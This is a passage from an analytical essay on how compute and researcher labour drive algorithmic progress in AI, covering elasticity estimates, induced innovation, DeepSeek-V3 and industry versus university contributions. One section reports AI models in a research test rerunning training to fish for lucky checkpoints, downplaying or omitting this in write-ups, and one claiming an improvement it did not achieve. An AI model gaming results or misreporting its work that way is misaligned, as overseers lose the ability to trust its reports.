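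They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the right-hand column, but 0.89 is below 1, so by their definition the inputs are complements in that version. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also consistent with complements.

The biggest weakness is that the panel contains no measurements of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one reported figure, for OpenAI in 2024. The baseline result would still hold if the true ratio were different but steady.

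The near-frontier version has more serious problems. If K is always a third of K_train, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The regression can therefore show only whether headcount moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute, not how laboratories adjusted the number of experiments when experiments became more expensive. If experiments and staff were perfect complements, a constant number of experiments would need a constant number of staff, yet OpenAI grew from dozens of employees to thousands. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the close fit, with 98 per cent of the variation explained, isn't reassuring.

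The baseline has a different problem because it counts raw FLOP. If better algorithms let a laboratory learn more from each FLOP, as Davidson argues, the price of useful compute has fallen much faster than chip prices. Allowing for this moves the estimate of σ towards 1. For example, if compute per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, algorithms improved threefold a year and wages stayed flat, an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 1.3. Labour and compute would still be substitutes, but only weakly. The adjustment does not change the near-frontier version, because better algorithms improve frontier runs and experiments equally.

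Both versions have other limits. The headcounts include operations and product staff, the companies' spending may itself have affected prices, and the sample is only four companies. Whitfill and Wu urge caution. Their argument against the baseline is still reasonable. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed greatly. The results give good reason to doubt that compute and labour are easy substitutes, but only weak evidence that they are perfect complements.

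### How laboratories divide their compute

The figure Whitfill and Wu used came from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute implies that research used nine times as much compute as final training. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27. Part of the difference may come from how compute is categorized, since a company could count large test runs and unreleased models as either research or training.

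If the nine-to-one ratio is closer to the truth, OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times larger by giving up everything else. It didn't, which suggests that it expected more from research than from scale alone. This supports the effort explanation only in a broad sense, because the research used most of the company's development compute. We also can't infer σ from the split, because a laboratory would buy many chips for experiments if it couldn't do research without them, but also if chips were a cheap replacement for staff.

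### More researchers or better ones

The production function treats labour as a single quantity, although research consists of many different tasks. In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen concluded that AI could speed up coding and debugging in particular. The researchers he interviewed disagreed substantially about when AI could do all their work. If the tasks depend on each other, faster coding speeds up research only until another task limits the pace.

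*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology has two separate effects. It raises the amount of AI research input from each unit of compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A laboratory that can run a million copies of an AI that programs well has gained a lot from the first effect, but it will still have to wait for humans if the copies can't judge which experiments are worth running.

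Even excellent researchers may not be able to work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice as much, whereas two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. Standard models allow for some duplication through λ, an exponent on research input. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research input speeds up progress tenfold. But these models set no upper limit on the speed of progress, so enough researchers could in principle double efficiency in ten minutes.

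Trammell finds this implausible because experiments often have to happen in order. If a project needs five experiments that each take a month and depend on the one before, it takes five months however many people work on it. More chips would let a laboratory run several such sequences at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances would shorten each sequence. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research input a field can use at once. The limit rises as the field develops better tools for parallel work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

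What happens after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it keeps pace with research input, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology itself, progress still becomes explosive, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

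Nobody has good estimates of which case applies. AIs doing research might be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they record. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group of people.

This objection applies more to forecasts than to the effort explanation of past progress. Trammell thinks a shortage of research input has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of doing research in parallel, as the effort explanation requires. The limit also applies to the number of researchers, not their quality, so more capable AI systems could speed up progress even where more copies could not.

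### An experiment budget without a human researcher

One way to separate research skill from compute is to supply the compute and vary the researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

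That invention, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), is a form of reinforcement learning that uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, as well as the usual score for each attempt. The feedback gives the model much more detail about what went wrong.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and comparing scores after similar training times reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did.

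Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. With a larger budget, a researcher who works like this would report higher scores without having found a better method.

Owen and Bye conclude from later tests that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

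So experiment compute is not enough without research skill, which includes debugging and persistence as well as inspiration. This supports the premise that better research would get more from the same compute, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute a skilled researcher needs. The comparison would isolate skill completely only if we knew that the human team had also stayed within 3,000 GPU-hours, including its failed attempts. The comparison also favours humans, because it uses a method that worked well enough to publish. Many human teams given the same task and budget would probably have fallen short of it too.

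Comparing AI systems with each other avoids that bias. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set several models to work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. The human record is 2,600 steps, down from a baseline of 3,290. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Fable 5, which had failed Epoch's test, was one of two that did much better than the others. No model found a fundamentally new method, and every successful change resembled one that people had already published.

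## How growing compute budgets steer what researchers look for

In tests of AI systems as researchers, the organisers set both the budget and the goal. Human researchers usually choose their own problems, based partly on the compute they have or expect to have. Besides allowing more experiments and making old inventions more useful, growing budgets have therefore probably influenced which inventions exist. Economists call this induced innovation and have studied it since the 1930s.

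### Prices and the direction of invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks asked why most inventions seemed to save labour and so few saved capital. The only clear capital-saving case he could name was wireless. He argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, so inventors looked for ways to use less of it. He called such inventions induced and all others autonomous.

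A change in compute prices can also bring known methods into use because they have become worthwhile. For example, the Transformer's compute savings over the LSTM grow with the size of the training run, without any new invention. Steering, by contrast, happens when researchers look for something new because compute has become cheap.

Hicks inferred steering from the pattern of inventions, which is weak evidence. He considered whether the science of the period favoured machinery anyway, but rejected the idea mainly because he saw no reason in physics for it. The same doubt applies to AI. Many successful methods work better in large training runs, but that might be a property of neural networks rather than a result of what researchers looked for.

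Hicks also left a gap in the theory. A firm gains as much from saving a dollar on machines as from saving a dollar on wages, so why would it look for labour savings in particular? Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gave a fuller account with two opposing forces. The price effect directs invention towards scarce inputs, because what they produce is expensive. The market-size effect directs it towards abundant inputs, because an invention earns more when there is more of the input to use it with. In the basic model, with existing technology held fixed, the reward for improving the use of input K relative to input L is proportional to

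(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If K becomes ten times more abundant and σ is 2, the relative reward roughly triples. If σ is 0.5, it falls to a tenth, and inventors do better by making the scarce input go further.

Both forces have plausible counterparts in AI. A method that cuts training costs by 5 per cent saves $50,000 on a $1 million run and $50 million on a $1 billion run, so abundant compute raises the reward for using compute well. Abundant compute also makes expert time and good human-written text relatively scarce, which gives researchers a reason to develop synthetic data and programs that check a model's answers. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ don't show which force is stronger, because they concern the inputs to research, not to a trained model.

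### A choice between two projects

Suppose a laboratory can develop only one of two innovations. The first doubles efficiency at every scale, while the second has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 in today's largest runs and 10 in runs with a thousand times as much compute. If the second innovation's gain follows a power law between those two points, it equals 1.2 × s^0.307, where s is a run's compute relative to today's largest runs. The table assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year.

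| Time from now | Size of largest run | Constant innovation | Growing innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 17 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | about 1,000 | 2 | about 10 |

The growing innovation overtakes the constant one after about 14 months. A student who must publish within a year should therefore choose the constant innovation, while a company planning the model after next should choose the growing one, even if they agree on every experimental result. In a test at a tenth of today's scale, the growing innovation has a gain of only 0.6. Someone with a fixed budget would see that as a failure, but someone who expects a much larger budget would see a promising trend.

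Even a small chance of very large training runs can influence a research programme, so uncertainty about budgets matters less than one might expect. Suppose a laboratory's compute budget will either stay the same or grow a thousandfold. If the laboratory wants the most doublings of efficiency on average, it should choose the innovation whose benefit grows with compute when the chance of budget growth is above 24 per cent. If it instead measures the benefit by the extra compute it would otherwise have to buy, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough, because the larger runs cost so much more. This second calculation overstates the savings, since a company without the innovation would probably settle for a worse model before it spent ten times as much.

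Larger budgets also raise the value of innovations that improve efficiency by the same factor at every scale, since doubling the efficiency of a $1 billion run is worth far more than doubling that of a $1 million run. Laboratories therefore have reason to hire more researchers of every kind as their runs grow, so growth in compute may have caused some of the historical growth in research effort.

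### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument about compute and AI methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

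In Sutton's account, growing compute did little to steer what most researchers looked for. He writes that most of them worked as though compute were constant, because it grew substantially only over a slightly longer period than a typical project. They mostly chose the equivalent of the table's constant innovation. Compute then grew, and the field adopted search and learning methods that a minority had pursued. This selection among existing ideas can leave a field full of methods that favour large runs, even if hardly anyone planned for large runs.

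It is more plausible that compute budgets have steered research in recent years. Since 2020, scaling laws have let laboratories forecast what larger runs will achieve, and companies now plan their computing clusters years ahead. Sutton's essay may also have persuaded some researchers to look for methods that scale. But it is limited evidence about the past, because it describes four successes and doesn't count the ideas that needed a lot of compute and failed.

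### Ideas that suit the chips

The type of compute matters as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The networks became practical only after researchers in the 2000s repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games and animation. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

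This history shows that hardware can delay an idea for decades. It is weaker evidence that hardware steers researchers, because some kept developing neural networks throughout that time. Hooker's example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, is better evidence. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication, which gives researchers a reason to work on something else. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

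The Transformer provides better evidence, because its inventors explained their choices. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to avoid a basic limitation of recurrent networks such as the LSTM. A recurrent layer takes n steps to process a passage of n tokens, because each step must wait for the one before. An attention layer processes all the tokens at once, in a fixed number of steps.

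Attention needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer only when the text has fewer tokens than d, the number of values that represent each token. For n tokens, attention's operations grow as n²·d and a recurrent layer's as n·d². With d at 512, as in Vaswani and colleagues' base model, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document. Parallel chips can still do the larger calculation without waiting for one token's result before starting the next. Vaswani and colleagues also chose between two forms of attention with similar theoretical complexity, and preferred the one that could use highly optimised matrix-multiplication code.

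"Attention Is All You Need" cites three earlier designs that were also meant to reduce sequential computation. Several groups were therefore looking for the same thing around the same time, and the obvious explanation is the spread of parallel chips. But that means the kind of chip steered the research, rather than the growth of compute budgets. The paper presents the Transformer as a way to train with less compute at 2017 budgets, and its case doesn't depend on future runs being much larger.

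Algorithms also influence the growth of compute. Parallel training made it practical to use far more compute on a single model. Comparisons in FLOP miss this advantage because they count operations and ignore how long training takes. Chip designers design for methods they expect to last. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can create a market for new hardware, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. Some of the growth in useful compute since 2017 therefore results from the Transformer's success.

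### DeepSeek-V3 and scarce chips

If abundant compute steers researchers towards methods that use a lot of it, scarce compute should steer them towards methods that use less. DeepSeek is the usual example. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second on the H800, down from 900 on the H100. DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand because of policy and regulatory constraints.

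Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million hours on the faster H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. DeepSeek's engineers made several choices that saved compute.

| Choice | What it saves | Main reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory: 70 kilobytes stored per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B | Efficient use of the finished model |
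| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic: 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion | Cheaper training |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Up to half the time and memory of 16-bit arithmetic | Cheaper training |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic between chips in one machine | The H800's slower links |
| At most four machines per token | Traffic between machines | Slow links between machines |

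Latent attention compresses the attention heads' records of earlier tokens into one short vector per token, which all the heads share. The model then reconstructs each head's record from that vector. Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided, divides each layer's calculations among several chips and so requires constant communication between them.

The 8-bit arithmetic needed the most careful engineering. Less precise numbers are faster to multiply, but rounding errors build up when the chip adds thousands of products. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision during this addition, so DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise registers after every 128 products. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

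Most of the elevenfold difference in chip hours comes from the mixture of experts. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 used 9.8 times fewer operations per token. That leaves a factor of about 1.1 for everything else, including the 8-bit arithmetic and the slower links, which would have had opposite effects. Latent attention contributed little because it mainly helps after training. The elevenfold figure is not a clean compute-equivalent gain, because the two models learned from different text and DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 in post-training.

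### Whether scarcity caused these choices

DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Meta had far more chips and did not use a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a standard dense Transformer instead to make training as stable as possible. The theory predicts this contrast, since a company with plenty of compute can spare the compute for a wasteful design that is less likely to go wrong.

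But Google researchers had published a version of the mixture of experts in 2017, so scarcity didn't produce it. Vaswani and colleagues list it among the translation models they compare with the Transformer. Barnett attributes only five of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek. The company had already used both latent attention and its own form of the mixture of experts in its previous model. It says these methods make the model cheap to train and efficient to run, which would appeal to a developer with any number of chips. Scarcity is more likely to have encouraged DeepSeek to adopt and refine them early.

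The engineers cite the H800 to explain two of the choices, but only one explanation is convincing. The chip's slower connections directly explain why they avoided tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues also present the limit of four machines per token as a response to the H800, on which connections within a machine are about four times as fast as those between machines. But on an unrestricted H100 the ratio would have been about nine to one, giving them even more reason to keep traffic inside each machine.

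DeepSeek was also short of chips only compared with its largest rivals. It wanted a frontier model, and its most important saving came from a method that Josephson and Sanderson classify as most useful at large scale. This kind of scarcity may encourage researchers to get more from big runs rather than look for methods that work best in small ones.

Forecasts about export controls disagree partly because a case like this fits several views. Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery of compute-dependent innovations, while Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. Barnett also suggests that strict limits might shift research towards innovations that take less compute to develop and suit smaller systems. His catalogue can't test this because it covers a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. A direct test would compare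 how research topics changed after October 2022 at Chinese laboratories and at similar laboratories elsewhere. It would also need to account for imitation, since DeepSeek's success gave laboratories everywhere a reason to copy its methods.

### Evidence that could reveal steering

The simpler explanation, that old innovations yield larger gains at scale, could be true even if researchers never changed their behaviour. A list of the methods in today's models can't show whether growing compute budgets also steered research, because methods that scale well would dominate the list in either case.

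A study of training methods would be more informative if it included those nobody adopted. It could take a random sample of the methods researchers proposed each year and test each at several scales. If researchers who expected larger budgets proposed methods whose gains rose more steeply with compute, that would be evidence of steering. If the proposals stayed much the same but developers increasingly adopted those with steeper gains, the explanation would be selection.

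The two accounts can also be tested by timing. If researchers choose projects based on the compute they expect to have, they should start new kinds of projects when their laboratory orders a much larger cluster, before the chips arrive. Under the simpler account, nothing should change until the training runs grow.

Following Hicks, we can already ask whether an individual invention would have been worthwhile before prices changed. The Transformer would have been, since it beats the LSTM even in very small runs. Chinchilla's rule was hardly worth finding until budgets grew, and researchers then found it within a few years, so it is a stronger example than the Transformer of budget size steering research.

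However, compute budgets don't entirely determine what researchers look for. The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, whose competitors have no reason to care about large runs, but developers of very large models later adopted it.

### Dividing the credit between labour and compute

When compute budgets steer research, it is harder to say how much of the progress came from compute. Suppose the laboratory with two possible projects chose the innovation whose gain grows with compute, and budgets did grow a thousandfold. The innovation now gives a tenfold gain. An analyst who holds compute at its original level finds a 1.2-fold gain and credits the remaining factor of 8.3 to compute. That factor is 92 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

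Without the prospect of larger budgets, though, the laboratory would have developed the constant innovation and gained a factor of 2. Compared with that, growth in compute added only a factor of 5, or 70 per cent. The researchers were equally able in both cases, but measuring at fixed compute makes those who expected larger budgets look less productive, because they were aiming at a different scale.

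The same problem affects Forethought's much lower estimate of efficiency gains with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It measures how well inventions from a period of rapid compute growth work in small runs. If researchers had known that runs would stay small, they might have found inventions that worked better at that scale.

Steering could also bias estimates of how easily labour and compute replace each other in research. Hicks observed that some induced inventions make substitution easier. An elasticity estimated from ten years of company data may therefore include the benefit of methods that researchers developed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Automation would reverse that price change and suddenly make research labour cheap relative to compute. Laboratories would then need methods that require fewer experiments, and until someone found them, extra researchers might be a poorer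 substitute for chips than the historical estimate suggests.

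## Whether innovations come from compute-rich laboratories or from universities

If finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, the organisations that own the compute should find most of them. Epoch AI makes this argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), pointing out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI considers this evidence for the argument even if the ideas themselves did not need much compute.

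But large companies also hire more researchers, pay them better and publish more widely cited papers. Any of these could make companies look more inventive than universities even if compute had no effect on discovery. Secrecy makes companies look less inventive, because nobody can count the methods they don't publish.

### The gap in compute

Industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who measured size by number of parameters. Eastwood, summarising the paper for MIT's business school in *Study*, writes that industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academia's.

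Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found a similar shift in training compute. Among 650 notable models, university laboratories built about 65 per cent of those in the top quarter for compute for their time in the early 2010s, and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. The gap is smaller in everyday research. In 2,333 papers from a leading 2021 conference, industry teams reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, but only about 30 per cent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

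In 2025, companies alone built 87 of the 95 notable models in Epoch AI's database, and universities alone built one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's definition of "notable" favours rich developers, because a model can qualify just by costing more than a million dollars to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). The count also doesn't show where the methods used in each model were invented. Meta trained Llama 3 with the optimizer AdamW, from the University of Freiburg, and the normalization method RMSNorm, from the University of Edinburgh.

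Universities have little compute, but enough for some important experiments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four Nvidia A100 chips, running at a third of their theoretical speed, could repeat every experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper in about 27 hours, but would need eight years for the experiments behind Chinchilla's rule.

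### Tracing methods to their first publication

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, asked which companies invented the methods used in large language models. They chose the ten models that had used the most training compute by June 2023, leaving out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because their developers had published too little about them. They took a list of methods from a survey of the field, traced each one through citations to the paper that first introduced it, and recorded which of the ten models used it.

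Of the 26 methods that met the criteria, Google introduced 14 (not counting DeepMind), OpenAI five and Meta three. When each method is counted once for every model that used it, the totals are 55 for Google, 19 for OpenAI and 13 for Meta.

These figures compare companies only with one another. Cottier and colleagues left out methods, such as the Adam optimizer, whose authors all worked at universities when they published, so the 26 can't show how much universities contributed.

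Tracing origins also takes judgement, and Cottier and colleagues call some of their choices "somewhat arbitrary". For example, they credit layer normalization to Google, although two of the paper's three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google. Job moves can also lead to wrong attributions. The original paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had no industry affiliation. The publication database they used listed a 2017 reprint under OpenAI, because one of its authors worked there by then, so they removed the reprint by hand.

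### A count that includes universities

Barnett catalogues 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, assigning 29 to industry and seven to universities in the appendix. The seven include AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention and byte-pair encoding.

Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek developed five of the innovations in its model, and Meta developed four of those in Llama 3. Excluding these nine lowers companies' share from 81 to 74 per cent (20 of the remaining 27), so self-citation exaggerates industry's lead only slightly.

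Six of the seven university innovations took less compute than training GPT-2, compared with 15 of the 29 from companies. We would expect this if a lack of compute kept universities out of expensive research. However, work labelled "academic" can still use a lot of compute. The seventh innovation, a method of finishing training on high-quality data, took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the experiments for Chinchilla's rule. It came from the large team that built the DCLM-Baseline corpus, with researchers from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute as well as many universities. Another university project, on spreading long texts over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

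### Where the researchers work

Companies may produce most innovations because most researchers work for them. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. By 2019, 68 per cent of the researchers worked outside universities, up from 48 per cent in 2001. If researchers in both sectors were equally inventive, companies would produce about 18 of the 27 innovations that remain after removing self-citations. They actually produced 20, which leaves little difference for compute to explain. The comparison is rough, because the employment figures cover one country in one year, while the innovations come from several countries over a decade.

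Companies can also outbid universities for the best researchers. In 2021, the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in academia (both in 2015 dollars). The share of young academic AI researchers who left for large, established companies each year rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017.

Compute could still lead to innovations indirectly, by attracting the people who make them. Some researchers probably join companies because they want to use the chips. A comparison that adjusts for headcount would hide this effect. A public computing programme that cannot serve all its good applicants could test for a direct effect by allocating machine time among them by lottery, then checking whether developers later adopted more methods from the winners than from the losers.

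### What universities study

Counting papers instead of people makes industry look far more productive. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). Universities produced 4,851 of the papers and companies 1,425. Barnett's catalogue has 18 company innovations and three university ones from the same years. A company paper was about 20 times as likely as a university paper to introduce one of these innovations, or 11 times as likely without the self-citations.

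Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of topic. Barnett's catalogue covers only pretraining, which was the focus of 13 per cent of the papers. Those papers also reported significantly more GPUs than papers on later stages. Besiroglu and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2021 the share of papers from purely academic teams fell most in the areas of machine learning where abstracts increasingly mentioned compute. A researcher with four GPUs has good reason to study how existing models behave instead of working on pretraining.

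This is better evidence for the importance of compute than the raw count of innovations. A shortage of compute seems to keep many academics from working on pretraining at all, even though some of the most useful discoveries there took only small experiments. But it may not be the only barrier. In *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 conference papers, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) found that large companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities had both increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012. They attribute the widening gap between large companies and lower-ranked universities to compute, but the top universities also attract stronger students and have closer ties to industry.

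### Citation habits

Both catalogues rely on citations, so they will miss methods that developers used without citing. They may also favour papers from well-known companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a median of 86 citations for papers with industry funding, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than average.

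Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) reports that industry teams also produced more of the models that set records on standard tests. Those records may depend heavily on compute, though, since a team can set one by training a larger model with known methods.

Across ordinary research, compute and citations are only weakly related. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail about their hardware, the 20 per cent with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the total computing capability each year but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjustment for topic and year, ten times the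 computing capability was associated with a citation ranking only 3.5 percentage points higher.

That is reassuring for researchers with few chips, but it is weak evidence about algorithmic progress, because a paper can collect thousands of citations without reducing the compute anyone needs. The measure of capability also leaves out how long the chips ran, so a team that used eight chips for a year counts the same as one that used them for a day.

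### Nine innovations compared

The table compares the compute-equivalent gains of innovations from compute-rich laboratories and from universities, using the experiments and estimates described earlier. The gains for the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule are for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Innovation | Developers | Compute of published experiments (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | not known | 1.67 (as AdamW) |
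| Layer normalization, 2016 | University of Toronto; one author also at Google | not known | 1.4–1.8 |
| Rotary position encoding, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, China | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4–1.9 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Stanford University and the University at Buffalo | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | about 1; saves time |
| Direct preference optimization, 2023 | Stanford University | not known | not measured |
| Muon, 2024 | Independent and university researchers | not known | 1.1–2 |
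| Transformer, 2017 | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 352 |
| SwiGLU, 2020 | Google | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla's rule, 2022 | DeepMind | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7 |

Rotary encoding shows why "industry" is a poor stand-in for "compute-rich". Barnett classes it as a company innovation, but Zhuiyi, the company that developed it, was not a frontier laboratory, and its researchers reported using hardware equivalent to a single H100.

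FlashAttention depended on knowledge of how chips work. Attention produces a very large table of numbers, with an entry for each pair of tokens. Earlier software spent much of its running time writing this table to the chip's main memory and reading it back. FlashAttention calculates the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the processors, and never stores the whole table. It gives the same result as the earlier software, so the inventors didn't need a frontier-sized run. Two Google researchers had published a related way to save memory about six months earlier, using even less compute.

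Direct preference optimization, developed at Stanford, simplified a stage of post-training. Developers had been training a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The new method skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Meta later used it for Llama 3. The Stanford researchers could do this work without a large cluster only because they tested the method on models that others had already pretrained.

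Noam Shazeer, the SwiGLU paper's only author, found SwiGLU by testing several versions of one step in the Transformer, and jokingly credited their success to "divine benevolence". More compute makes this kind of search easier, but four A100 GPUs could have repeated all of his experiments in about 15 days. Of the nine innovations, only Chinchilla's rule was clearly beyond an ordinary university group.

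### Weighing innovations by their effect

A simple count of innovations gives SwiGLU the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the total gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, both of which came from companies owned by Alphabet. Most of the rest comes from an assumed factor of 2 for Google's version of mixture of experts. By this measure, universities contributed very little.

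The result depends on what the account leaves out. It starts with the LSTM, so it gives no credit to the university researchers who introduced that network in 1997. It credits the Transformer with the whole move away from LSTMs, although attention came from a 2014 translation network developed largely at the University of Montreal. Chinchilla's rule corrected an earlier one from OpenAI researchers, so the mistake also came from a compute-rich laboratory.

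Credit for the smaller refinements is more evenly spread. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the university methods AdamW and RMSNorm account for about 34 per cent of the combined gain from five refinements, again on a logarithmic scale. Rotary encoding accounts for 21 per cent. The remaining 45 per cent comes from SwiGLU and from moving normalization to before each step, which Cottier and colleagues trace to researchers at Meta. These shares are valid only if the gains multiply, and they probably understate the value of AdamW in frontier runs because those runs use large batches.

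Weighting by effect also makes the result depend heavily on one invention, the Transformer. If a university group had published it in 2017, most of the credit would have gone to academia, with no change in who owned the compute. Such a group could have afforded the experiments, so Google's lead by this measure is weak evidence that discovery requires a lot of compute. Chinchilla's rule is stronger evidence, but its gain is about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's.

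### Unpublished methods

None of these counts includes innovations that companies keep secret. According to Stanford HAI, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025. Industry's contribution to each year's hundred most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, even as companies built a growing share of notable models. The drop may reflect more secrecy rather than fewer ideas.

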